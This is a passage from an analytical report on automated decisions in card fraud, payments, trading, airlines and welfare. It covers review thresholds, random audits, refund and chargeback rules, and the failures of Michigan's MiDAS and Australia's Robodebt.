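Worldline's investigators check about 100 cards a day, a number the company chose based on cost and how it organizes the work. The data contain about 200,000 transactions a day. The review threshold is the score of the hundredth-riskiest card. If fraud doubles one day, the investigators still check 100 cards, so the threshold rises even though the bank would want it to fall.

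### Approving, reviewing or blocking

A fraud system can block a legitimate payment or approve a fraudulent one, so many firms set two thresholds. The software approves payments with low scores and blocks those with high scores, and a person reviews the rest.

Firms can set both limits with the same comparison of costs. Suppose approving a fraud costs $120, blocking a legitimate payment costs $30 in lost business and goodwill, and a review costs $3. Approving is cheaper than reviewing when the chance of fraud is below 2.5%, as before. Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when the chance that the payment is legitimate is below 10% ($3 divided by $30), so when the chance of fraud is above 90%. Payments with a chance of fraud between 2.5% and 90% go to a person.

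This band is wide, but it contains few payments if most scores are low. It also narrows as reviews become more expensive. At a 20% chance of fraud, approving and blocking both have an expected loss of $24. If a review costs $24 or more, no payment is worth reviewing, and the software should approve payments below 20% and block those above it.

A person can review a case in the middle band before the firm decides it only if the decision can wait. An online shop can hold a parcel for an hour while someone checks the order, but a bank's analysts usually see a card payment only after the software has approved it.

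### Why thresholds go out of date

Disputes can take months to arrive, so a bank has to set its thresholds using old payments. If thieves have since changed their methods, a threshold that used to be right lets through payments that a person should review.

Investigators check the cards the model scores as riskiest, so they learn most about the kinds of fraud it already recognizes. Carcillo and colleagues warn that a model trained only on these results learns from an unrepresentative sample. If the model gave a new kind of fraud low scores, investigators would not see it until cardholders reported it.

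### Random audits

Random checks like the ones banks give their investigators can also measure how often the software's unreviewed decisions are wrong. If the true error rate is *a*, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, a firm needs 149 checks without an error. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm needs 2,995, which would occupy Worldline's investigators for a month.

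Random checks also use time that could go to suspicious cases. When Carcillo and colleagues spent 5 of each day's 100 checks on random payments, their system found significantly less fraud than when every check went to the highest-scoring payments. Only about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so five random checks a day would find about one fraud every 100 days. They got better results by labeling 1,000 random payments a day as legitimate without checking them and adding those to the model's training data. Only about two of the 1,000 would be mislabeled. But the bank can't use these labels to measure its error rate, because no one checked them.

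Deng tested how much automation random audits could justify. His method lets software approve or block a group of cases only if past audits show that its error rate is below a stated limit, and a person reviews everything else. He applied it to three sets of past transactions and simulated the audits, with audit results arriving three periods late (a period was a day in the e-commerce data and an hour in the card data).

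| Data | Limit on fraud among approved cases | Share audited at random | Automated | Reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce payments | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automated cases. In the e-commerce data, people decided 15.6% of the cases, but including audits they reviewed 24.1%, over 50% more.

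Auditing more payments can reduce the total that people review. When Deng varied the audit rate in the e-commerce data, people reviewed 27.0% of payments at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. With too few audits, there was less evidence to justify automation, but auditing too many payments took up the analysts' time. Only the bitcoin data ever provided enough evidence to block transactions automatically.

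The averages also don't show busy periods. A team able to review 30% of cases would have fallen short in 8.8% of periods in the e-commerce data and 55.8% in the card data.

### What past audits cannot guarantee

Deng also proves that audits and scores alone cannot guarantee today's error rate. Two banks could have identical records up to this morning, including every score, audit and known outcome. At the first, every payment the software approves today is legitimate, while at the second, thieves have just found a way around the model and every approved payment is fraudulent. Because today's outcomes are not yet known, any procedure that relies on the records has to make the same decision at both banks. If it allows automatic approval, every approval at the second bank will be an error.

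To exclude the second bank, a firm has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can change. In one of Deng's examples, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15.2 days had found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. After allowing for chance, the method put the rate at no more than 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. The remaining 0.094 percentage points, spread over 15.2 days, is about 0.006 points a day. If the firm thinks fraud could rise faster than that, it should not approve this group automatically.

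The results in the table assume no change over time. When Deng allowed the fraud rate in the e-commerce data to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, automation fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. He tried to estimate a realistic allowance from the earlier data, but the audits were too sparse, and the estimated possible change between periods was 8 to 16 times the error limit. A firm therefore has to choose an allowance that its records may not support. If the allowance is too low, the safeguard can fail almost completely. In a simulated test where the risk was slightly above the limit, a method that assumed no change wrongly allowed automation in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with about 4% when the allowance was correct.

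In Deng's tests, a simpler policy of thresholds fixed before the test period also kept the overall error rate within the limit in all three datasets. In the card data, it sent 29.1% of cases to review, compared with 46.0% under Deng's method. His method is better seen as a safeguard against changes that these datasets may not contain. The tests involved no real analysts. The method also limits the number of errors rather than their value, and in the card data, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments.

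### A threshold written into European law

European payment law links the checks on a payment to how much fraud the provider has measured. Banks and payment companies must normally apply strong customer authentication to online payments. They can skip it when their software rates a payment as low-risk, the amount is below a limit, and their own fraud rate is low enough. The extra check comes from the customer rather than an analyst, but the trade-off is similar, since the check prevents fraud and makes some customers give up. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits:

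| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

At the top of each band, the card limits correspond to an expected fraud loss of 13 cents, 15 cents and 5 cents per payment. The law is therefore stricter about payments near €500 than it would be if it held the expected loss constant.

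EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* explains that a provider's rate covers all its online card payments, not just those in one band. A provider with a rate of 0.10% can skip the check on payments up to €100, but not on those between €100 and €250.

*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the UK's copy of the relevant chapter, defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments over 90 days, including payments that went through the extra check. If a provider skips the check on a fifth of its payments by value and loses 0.3% of that money to fraud, but only 0.05% of the rest, its overall rate is 0.10% and it still qualifies for the €100 band. Providers must record fraud separately for the payments they exempt, so a regulator can ask for the figures that would show the higher rate on those payments.

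The software must also look for warning signs such as unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location. A provider that exceeds its limit must tell the regulator at once, and after two consecutive quarters above the limit it must stop using the exemption for that band. It can resume after one quarter within the limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires an auditor to check the provider's method, model and fraud rates every year. The auditor must come from outside the firm in the first year and at least every third year after that.

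This law also assumes that fraud rates change slowly. A provider's 90-day rate covers payments that are about 45 days old on average, and the two-quarter rule gives the provider time to reduce fraud while still exempting payments.

Providers widely use the exemption for online card payments, especially in larger countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules, but The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that most of the new package will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

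### Reviewers who see almost no errors

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends partly on which cases the software sends them. Under Mellon Bank's old fraud rules, analysts spent most days looking at accounts with nothing wrong.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found a target tended to give up sooner, even though the targets were no harder to see.

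The opposite problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

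These radiologists judged one image at a time and knew researchers were studying them. Cigna's doctors, who signed denials in batches, and people who approve an AI agent's actions one prompt after another probably have less reason to look closely. If reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, the threshold in the $3 and $120 example rises from 2.5% to 12.5%, and most of the firm's reviews are no longer worth the money.

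Lowering the threshold to be safe can make this worse. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 cases and 100 of them, or 10%, are errors. If reviewers miss 16% of the errors, as Wolfe's volunteers did at that rate, they catch 84. The firm then lowers its threshold, and the queue grows to 12,000 cases with 120 errors, a rate of 1%. If reviewers now miss 30% of the errors, they still catch 84, and the firm would be paying for twelve times as many reviews.

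## Undoing a wrong decision and paying for it

Reviewers miss errors and never see most cases, so a firm also needs a way to deal with wrong decisions after its software has acted. It can reverse the decision, compensate the person harmed, or arrange for someone else to cover the firm's loss. These are separate, so a bank can refund a scam victim in full without recovering any money from the criminal.

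### How a chargeback works

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy the $60 shoes online. The issuer's software approves the payment and the shop ships the shoes. Two weeks later the cardholder notices the charge and reports it to the issuer.

A credit card customer can withhold the disputed $60 during the investigation. With a debit card, the money has already left the account, so American law gives the bank ten business days to investigate. If the bank needs longer, it must usually return the money provisionally, and it then has up to 90 days to settle a dispute about a card purchase.

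The issuer sends the dispute through the card network with a reason code. The network takes $60 from the acquirer and passes it to the issuer, and the acquirer takes the $60 from the shop, usually plus a fee. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence, such as a delivery signature or a record that the order came from a phone the customer had used before. The issuer charges the customer again if the evidence is convincing. If the two sides still disagree, the network can rule on the dispute, but the loser may owe several hundred dollars in fees, so few shops would take a $60 dispute that far.

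The chargeback takes back the shop's payment, but the thief keeps the shoes. If the shop paid $40 for them and the chargeback fee is $20, it has lost $60. At a profit of $20 a pair, it has to sell three more pairs to recover.

Card networks' rules determine who bears the loss from fraud. The issuer generally pays if the shop read the card's chip, and the merchant generally pays if the purchase was online. An online merchant can usually shift the loss to the issuer by requiring an additional identity check, though some shoppers will abandon the purchase.

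### What the cardholder can lose

American law limits how much of the loss a bank can pass to its customer:

| Card | When the customer reports the theft | Most the customer can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Any time | $50 |
| Debit | Within two business days of learning that the card is missing | $50 |
| Debit | Later, but within 60 days of the bank statement | $500 |
| Debit | After that | No limit on money taken after the 60 days |

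Suppose a thief takes $400 in the two business days after a customer notices that her debit card is missing, and another $600 in the two days after that. She owes at most $50 if she reports the loss within the first two days, but could owe $500 if she waits until all four have passed. With a credit card she would owe at most $50 either way.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits on a customer's liability, even if she writes the PIN on her debit card, according to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook. *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, in the same publication, reports that bank examiners still find institutions that misread the 60-day deadline. A customer who reports a theft late loses the right to a formal investigation on the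 legal timetable, but the limits on her liability still apply.

If a credit card issuer sues a customer to collect on a charge, it also has to prove that she authorized it, according to PolicyRisk's *Liability of Holder of Credit Card*. America's Credit Unions, a trade body for lenders, complains about the credit card rules in *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*.

A bank can charge a customer less for unauthorized purchases than the law allows. Visa and Mastercard adopted "zero liability" rules around 2000, under which most cardholders owe nothing for these purchases if they took reasonable care of the card and reported the theft promptly.

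### Why the issuer doesn't call first

These protections give customers a reason to accept a system that approves doubtful payments without asking them. A cardholder who could lose $2,000 to a thief would want a phone call before every unusual purchase, but if she can't lose anything, she only has to check her statement weeks later, which gives the card issuer a free review of its decisions.

An issuer's reason to check a payment with the cardholder depends on who pays for fraud. Suppose a $200 online order has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, and checking costs $3. If the issuer had to bear the fraud, its expected loss would be $10, so checking would be worthwhile. But the merchant will bear it, and the issuer will only have to handle the dispute. If that costs $20, the issuer's expected loss is $1, so it approves the payment without checking.

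Expected fraud losses have not changed, but merchants now bear most of them and also pay when a dishonest customer disputes a genuine purchase. They therefore have good reason to score orders for fraud risk themselves or pay a company such as Antom to do it. A shop that fears chargebacks may also refuse honest customers whose payments the issuer would have approved.

### Instant transfers

A bank transfer is much harder to reverse than a card payment. An acquirer can recover $60 from a shop because the two have a contract and the shop has more sales coming. A criminal who receives a transfer can move the money to another account within minutes and disappear. In Britain, where the Faster Payments system delivers transfers almost immediately, sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of the scam claims they had to refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam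 Policies* (2026).

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal persuades the customer to send the money, for example by posing as a builder or as the bank. Identity checks don't help, because the real customer is making the payment. Take Five's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025* (2025) reports that customers get a full refund in more than 98% of cases of unauthorised fraud, where someone else made the payment. But APP scam victims depended for refunds on a voluntary code that only some banks had signed. Payments by AI agents may make the distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments harder to draw. A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) reports that the Treasury has asked how the rules on consent and liability should change for such payments.

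Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most scam victims. They normally have five business days to pay, according to Ramsey's article for the consumer group Which?, *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The limit is £85,000 per claim, although the regulator first planned £415,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The scheme excludes international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. A bank can also deduct up to £100 from a refund or refuse a customer who ignored warnings.

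The split matters most for the receiving bank, which previously paid at most a small part of the refunds and so had little financial reason to stop criminals from using its accounts. Over the first 18 months, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) counted 301,500 claims within the scheme, on which banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost. The average loss was therefore about £1,200, and each bank's half about £600. By the formula from the last section, a £6 phone call is worth making when the chance of a scam is above 1%, whereas a bank that bears none of the loss would never save money by making the call.

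### Holding a payment

The law also gives British banks time to make that decision. A transfer must normally reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. Since 30 October 2024, a sending bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by that deadline can hold the payment for up to three more days, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). Counted in business days, that means a payment ordered on Monday could wait until Friday. The bank can use the time only to decide whether to send the money. It must tell the customer about the delay and is liable for any resulting charges or interest.

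The receiving bank has less time and must normally make the money available within two hours, according to the law firm Freshfields, though the FCA's *FG24/6* gives guidance on handling suspicious incoming payments.

Banks use the same kind of scoring software here as for cards, but follow a suspicious score with a slower procedure. One firm told Frontier that the refund rules prompted its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then added machine-learning models, held riskier payments for checks before releasing them, and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast, though it was processing many more payments. Other firms have specialists who phone customers to try to talk them out of the payment, which they call "breaking the spell".

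This approach works because a wrong hold is easier to undo than a wrong approval. The bank can release a held payment after two days, but it usually can't recover money it sent to a criminal. A delay can still do harm that interest doesn't cover, for example if a buyer misses the deadline for a house deposit.

### Whether the refund rules reduced fraud

Frontier, which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of domestic scams fell by about 21% after the rules took effect, or £73 million a year. Banks' other costs, mostly for fraud prevention, rose by between £44 million and £56 million a year. That leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

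The share of scam losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The 65% is lower than the regulator's 88% because it includes scams outside the scheme. Frontier values the higher refund rate at £39 million a year to consumers, but this is only a transfer from banks. Consumers kept another £34 million that they would have lost without a refund if scams had continued at the old rate, so a little under half of their gain came from preventing fraud.

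The rules applied to every bank at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group to compare them with. It points out that scams fell most at the banks that had the highest rates beforehand, where the incentive was strongest. That fits its explanation, but banks with unusually bad figures in 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Some fraud may also have moved elsewhere. Losses from international scams, which the scheme excludes, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025.

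UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that Frontier undercounts scams that take a long time to discover. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise they are being scammed. Frontier acknowledges that it can't yet assess these scams.

In UK Finance's newer figures, losses to APP scams in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier and cases were 25% higher, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, not when the scam happens, and it includes international payments. But late reporting probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, and buyers usually notice that fairly soon. The improvement that Frontier measured may therefore not have lasted. The regulator plans to consult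 on changes in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

The regulator says there is no sign that refunds have made customers careless, as some people feared, because banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution. That rate is weak evidence because it depends on how strictly banks apply the exception. One firm in Frontier's data used it in more than a quarter of cases, and others never did. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy, so it can't have changed most people's behaviour yet.

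### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, meaning one made at a price far from the share's recent price. Canceling reverses the transaction completely, but the other party loses a trade it made in good faith and may already have sold the shares to somebody else.

After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. Trades made at a 50% discount stood. The exchanges chose the 60% limit afterward, so no one could have known during the crash which trades would be cancelled. New rules that September set the limits in advance.

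Under those rules, an exchange could normally cancel a trade in a $20 share if the price was at least 10% above or below the market price. If the fault affected more than 20 stocks, the threshold rose to 30%. Knight Capital's faulty program traded 154 stocks in August 2012, so the 30% threshold applied and the exchange cancelled trades in only six of them. If Knight had mistakenly paid $23 for a $20 share in just one stock, it could have asked for a cancellation, but because the fault affected 154 stocks, it had to keep the shares. The rules offered the least help with the kind of failure that could ruin a firm. Knight survived because investors put in $400 million within a week, in return for most of the company.

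### Ad credits and overbooked flights

When an ad platform finds that bots viewed an ad, it usually credits the advertiser's account and recovers the money from the site's owner where it can. The advertiser still loses the chance to reach a real customer, but a credit is a reasonable remedy when an impression costs a third of a cent. Platforms credit only the errors they recognize, so advertisers whose money went to made-for-advertising sites received no credit.

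Because airlines overbook, their software will sometimes cause a passenger to miss a flight. If she misses a wedding as a result, the airline can't undo that. American rules do require an airline to ask for volunteers first and to compensate most passengers it turns away against their will. Since January 2025, the maximum compensation for a long delay on a domestic trip has been $2,150.

Compensation affects how many tickets the software sells. Suppose one more ticket brings in $160 and turning a passenger away costs the airline $800. The airline gains from selling the ticket as long as the chance of having to turn someone away is below 160 ÷ 800 = 20%. If the cost doubled to $1,600, the airline would stop at 10%. Compensation doesn't reverse any individual decision, but it reduces the number of stranded passengers if the airline enters the true cost in its software.

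### Reversing, compensating and insuring

| Arrangement | What it reverses | Who receives money | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card chargeback | The payment, but not the delivery | Cardholder | Merchant or issuer |
| UK scam refund | Very little, since banks recover 16% of the value | Victim | Both banks, half each |
| Cancelled trade | The whole trade | Whoever got the bad price | The other party |
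| Credit for invalid ad traffic | Nothing | Advertiser | Site owner or platform |
| Denied-boarding compensation | Nothing | Passenger | Airline |

Only the cancelled trade comes close to undoing the act, and exchanges use it sparingly. The other arrangements mostly pay someone.

None of them insures the firm that made the mistake. Some merchants buy that protection from fraud-scoring companies, which check each order and reimburse the shop if an order they approved turns out to be fraudulent. If the fee is 1% of the price, the shop pays 60 cents on a $60 pair of shoes to avoid the risk of losing $60. The guarantee also gives the scoring company a direct reason to be accurate, whereas insurance that pays however poor the decision was weakens the firm's reason to avoid errors.

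Compensation works best when the loss was financial. Frontier cites a survey in which 85% of scam victims reported long-term effects, such as shame and distress, which a refund doesn't remove. Money paid after an insurance appeal can't make up for delayed treatment, and a company that leaks medical records can't make them private again.

### Which came first

If automation required a way to undo errors, the protections should be older than the automated systems. The dates are mixed:

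| Decision | Automation | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Real-time fraud scoring, 1992 | $50 limit for credit cards, 1970, and a limit for debit cards, 1978 |
| Airline seats | American Airlines' Dinamo, by 1988 | Compensation for denied boarding, 1967 |
| American share trades | Automated quotes on the NYSE, 2003 | Fixed limits for cancelling trades, 2010 |
| British bank transfers | Faster Payments, 2008 | Compulsory scam refunds, 2024 |

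Card payments fit the claim best, though Congress did not pass the $50 limit to prepare for automation. Banks had mailed out millions of unrequested credit cards in the 1960s, and the same 1970 law banned the practice. The limit may still have made automatic approval easier to accept two decades later, but the dates alone can't show that cards would have failed without it.

Exchanges could cancel obviously mistaken trades at their own discretion before 2010, so traders had some protection earlier than the table suggests. British banks also had to refund most unauthorised transfers long before 2024. But for 16 years they had no general duty to refund payments that scammers tricked customers into making. These payments went through within seconds and victims had little chance of getting the money back, yet customers kept using the service. Health insurers also kept denying claims automatically,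 even though few patients appealed.

Automation can therefore last without reversibility when the people who bear the losses can't stop the firm or don't know the risk. The protections change who bears the losses, and sometimes how careful the firm is. The $50 limit moved card losses from customers to banks and merchants, who can recover them through prices. American debit fraud still rose as a share of spending. In Britain, banks tightened their controls once they had to reimburse customers for scams.

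## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Automation has lasted for years without a good way to undo its errors, so reversibility isn't necessary for it to last. Readers can test the other conditions the same way using the table below.

| | Short time limit | High volume | Bounded loss | Fast feedback | Reversible | Firm bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Yes, seconds at the till | Yes, billions of payments | Yes, the balance or credit limit | No, days to months | Partly, the money but not the goods | Partly, merchants pay for much of it |
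| Online ads | Yes, about 100 milliseconds | Yes, trillions of auctions | Yes, the campaign budget | Partly, clicks but not sales | No, only credits for bot traffic | Partly, advertisers pay while platforms keep their fees |
| Airline seats | Partly, for bookings but not for setting limits | Yes, thousands of departures a day | Yes, the revenue from a flight | Partly, closed classes hide demand | No, an empty seat is gone | Yes, apart from stranded passengers |
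| Share trading | Yes, microseconds | Yes, billions of messages | Only with limits that can stop trading | Yes, seconds | Rarely, by cancelling trades | Mostly, though other investors lose too |
| Health claims | No, weeks (except at pharmacies) | Yes, hundreds of millions a year | For the insurer, but not the patient | No, few patients appeal | Partly, the money but not delayed care | Wrong payments yes, wrong denials mostly no |
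| Property and motor claims | No, most claims can wait | Yes, for small claims | Yes, if people handle large claims | Partly, for car repairs but not thefts | Partly, by paying later | Wrong payments yes, wrong denials mostly no |

Full automation can become standard without a short time limit on decisions. The airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied recalculated its booking limits once a day, and health insurers usually have a month or more to pay. In card payments and trading, the short time limits are partly a result of automation.

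Fast feedback isn't necessary for an automated system to last either, since card scoring and ad auctions have both lasted without it. Slow feedback is expensive, though, as advertisers learned from made-for-advertising sites. Fast feedback seems to improve an automated system but not to determine whether it lasts.

Share trading, by contrast, has the time limit, the volume and the fast feedback, yet regulators still had to require limits on orders and positions. Competition may be one reason, because checking an order takes time and a firm that checks more thoroughly than its rivals could lose trades to them. A rule that binds every broker removes that disadvantage. But Knight Capital's failures look more like neglect than haste, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

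Volume and bounded loss are the only columns without an outright "no". High volume is easy to explain, because software is expensive to build but costs almost nothing per decision. Volume is also the least informative column, since these industries are well known partly for their volume.

A limit on losses is the better candidate for a necessary condition. In every industry something caps what the firm can lose: a credit limit, an ad budget, the price of a seat, or an adjuster who takes over when a house burns down. Knight had no working cap and needed a rescue within a week. But these caps protect the firm, and nothing similar limits the harm to a patient who goes without treatment.

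### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Two government systems show what happened when the losses fell on people with little power to object. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched benefit records for fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains that the software compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported each quarter and, if an employer didn't list wages by week, spread the total evenly over 13 weeks.

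Suppose a woman earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. The software would treat her as having earned $300 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven for which she had truthfully reported no earnings. It would then send her a questionnaire, perhaps to an online account she had stopped using. If she didn't reply within 10 days (14 by post), it would conclude that she had committed fraud. It would conclude the same if she replied that she had needed the money, even if she denied any intent to defraud.

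People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the agency could seize their tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

The agency stopped making fraud decisions by computer in August 2015, four months after claimants sued, and later reviewed the old cases. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of the first 22,427, or 93%. The final count, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017), covers 62,784 findings against 49,910 people. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an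 investigator.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much but had not intended fraud, and the software had no way to detect intent. The percentages therefore don't mean that 85% of the people owed nothing. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire. Even when someone did owe money, a fraud finding could turn a $7,000 debt into a $35,000 one.

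Investigators did better than the computer, although they may have received different cases. They still made many mistakes, partly because they could decide cases by following the same decision trees as the software. It is also hard to separate the cases decided by staff from those decided by the computer. The agency once estimated that about 14.8% of its findings were fully automatic, compared with 64% in the 2017 count. The gap probably depends on whether an employee's click at some stage counts as a human decision.

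Few people managed to contest a finding. Appeals settled 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and the queue for a judge, which included other kinds of unemployment cases, passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Objecting in time didn't always stop the agency from collecting. It billed Grant Bauserman for $19,910 and took his tax refund after he had protested, then decided three months later that he had been entitled to his benefits.

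His case led to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), which allowed claimants to seek damages from the state. The state had already begun refunding more than $20.8 million, and it then agreed to a $20 million settlement. The settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people are sharing it, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

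### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar shortcut on a much larger scale. From 2015, the government averaged people's income from tax records, compared the result with the welfare they had received, and demanded repayment of the apparent difference. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ. The aim was to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*.

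The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 each. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. An error rate like Michigan's would mean little here, because the government admitted that averaging gave it no proper legal basis for any of these debts, even where it had overpaid the person.

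Robodebt did produce feedback. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, and disability or distress prevented some recipients from answering the letters, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, according to the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

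The government then refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The total cost has passed A$2.4 billion (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)).

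### What the withdrawn systems change

Michigan's and Australia's systems both handled many cases and were still withdrawn, so volume does not protect a system from withdrawal. Michigan didn't have enough cases to need automation. The computer's findings and the appealed ones total about 67,700 over 22 months, and fewer than 20 full-time employees could have made them at an hour each. Australia's 20,000 notices a week would have been much harder to staff.

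The Australian case also weakens the idea that a firm always knows its maximum loss. A wrong debt notice must have seemed to cost the government almost nothing, since the recipient had to pay or prove it wrong. The government bore the cost years later, when a court dealt with hundreds of thousands of people together. Cigna faces a smaller version of this risk if its patients win permission to sue as a group of 3 million.

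Cigna's automatic denials lasted more than a decade, even though they resembled the two government systems in most other respects, with slow feedback, few appeals and errors that mainly harmed people outside the organization. The amounts of money involved may explain the difference, since a patient with a $350 laboratory bill has much less reason to hire a lawyer than someone facing a $35,000 demand. Governments also have constitutional duties that a private insurer doesn't. In all three cases, the pressure to change came mainly from courts, auditors and journalists.

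Who pays for errors therefore seems to affect how a system's faults come to light more than whether the system survives. The evidence can't settle this. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and the eight cases cover at most eight of them. Both withdrawn systems belonged to governments and are famous because they failed so badly, whereas a company that drops a mediocre system rarely publishes its reasons. Both withdrawn systems also relied on averaging, which gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work, and none of the six conditions measures whether the underlying rule is sound.

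### Better decisions or no choice

Automation may last because software decides better than people. If so, software should outperform people when a firm tests both on the same cases, and organizations without rivals should keep it too. Or firms may keep automation because they would otherwise lose customers to faster or cheaper competitors. In that case, it should persist even where its decisions are no better, and an organization without rivals should be able to go back to human decisions.

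Card fraud provides the best evidence that automation improved decisions. At Mellon Bank, the neural network clearly outperformed the old rules, but analysts worked from the output of both, so the test is weak evidence about how software compares with people deciding alone. Competition would keep card scoring in place even if it didn't improve decisions, because a shopper who has to wait for a phone call can use another card.

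The evidence from airline seats is mixed. Only one of the three nearly fully automated systems at Iberia clearly beat the usual combination of software and analysts, which airlines have generally kept. Competition also mattered, if Donald Burr was right that American Airlines' discounts ruined PEOPLExpress.

Trading fits the competitive explanation most closely. Prices on the New York Stock Exchange became slightly less accurate when the floor closed, but no firm could respond by quoting more slowly. In advertising, bid-shading software spread within months of the change in auction rules. But eBay switched off many of its search ads and lost little, so the pressure to keep up with other advertisers was weaker than its spending suggested.

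Health insurance denials fit neither explanation well. Cigna's software wasn't competing with a doctor's judgement, and patients whose employers choose their plan can't easily leave. The software saved the insurer money. Cost can favor automation even when there are no competitors, as it did in Australia.

Michigan gave the decisions back to trained staff. The competitive explanation predicts this for an agency whose claimants cannot go elsewhere, but the better-decisions explanation predicts it too, because the software had decided badly. A monopoly that dropped an accurate system would help distinguish the two explanations, but neither government case fits that description. On the present evidence, competition over speed and cost explains more of the cases, especially trading, and there is surprisingly little proof that software decides better than people.

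### Where the human work went

Automation changed people's work in much the same way in all six industries:

| | What people did before | What people do now |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Telephoned for authorization | Set thresholds, investigate alerts, handle disputes |
| Online ads | Negotiated blocks of impressions | Set budgets, choose sites, negotiate private deals |
| Airline seats | Searched for flights that needed attention | Adjust forecasts and limits, often on flights the software flags |
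| Share trading | Published quotes by hand | Write programs, set limits, stop faulty systems |
| Health claims | Processed claims one by one | Maintain rules, clear the manual queue, decide appeals |
| Property and motor claims | Inspected damage and set the payment | Handle large, disputed or suspicious claims |

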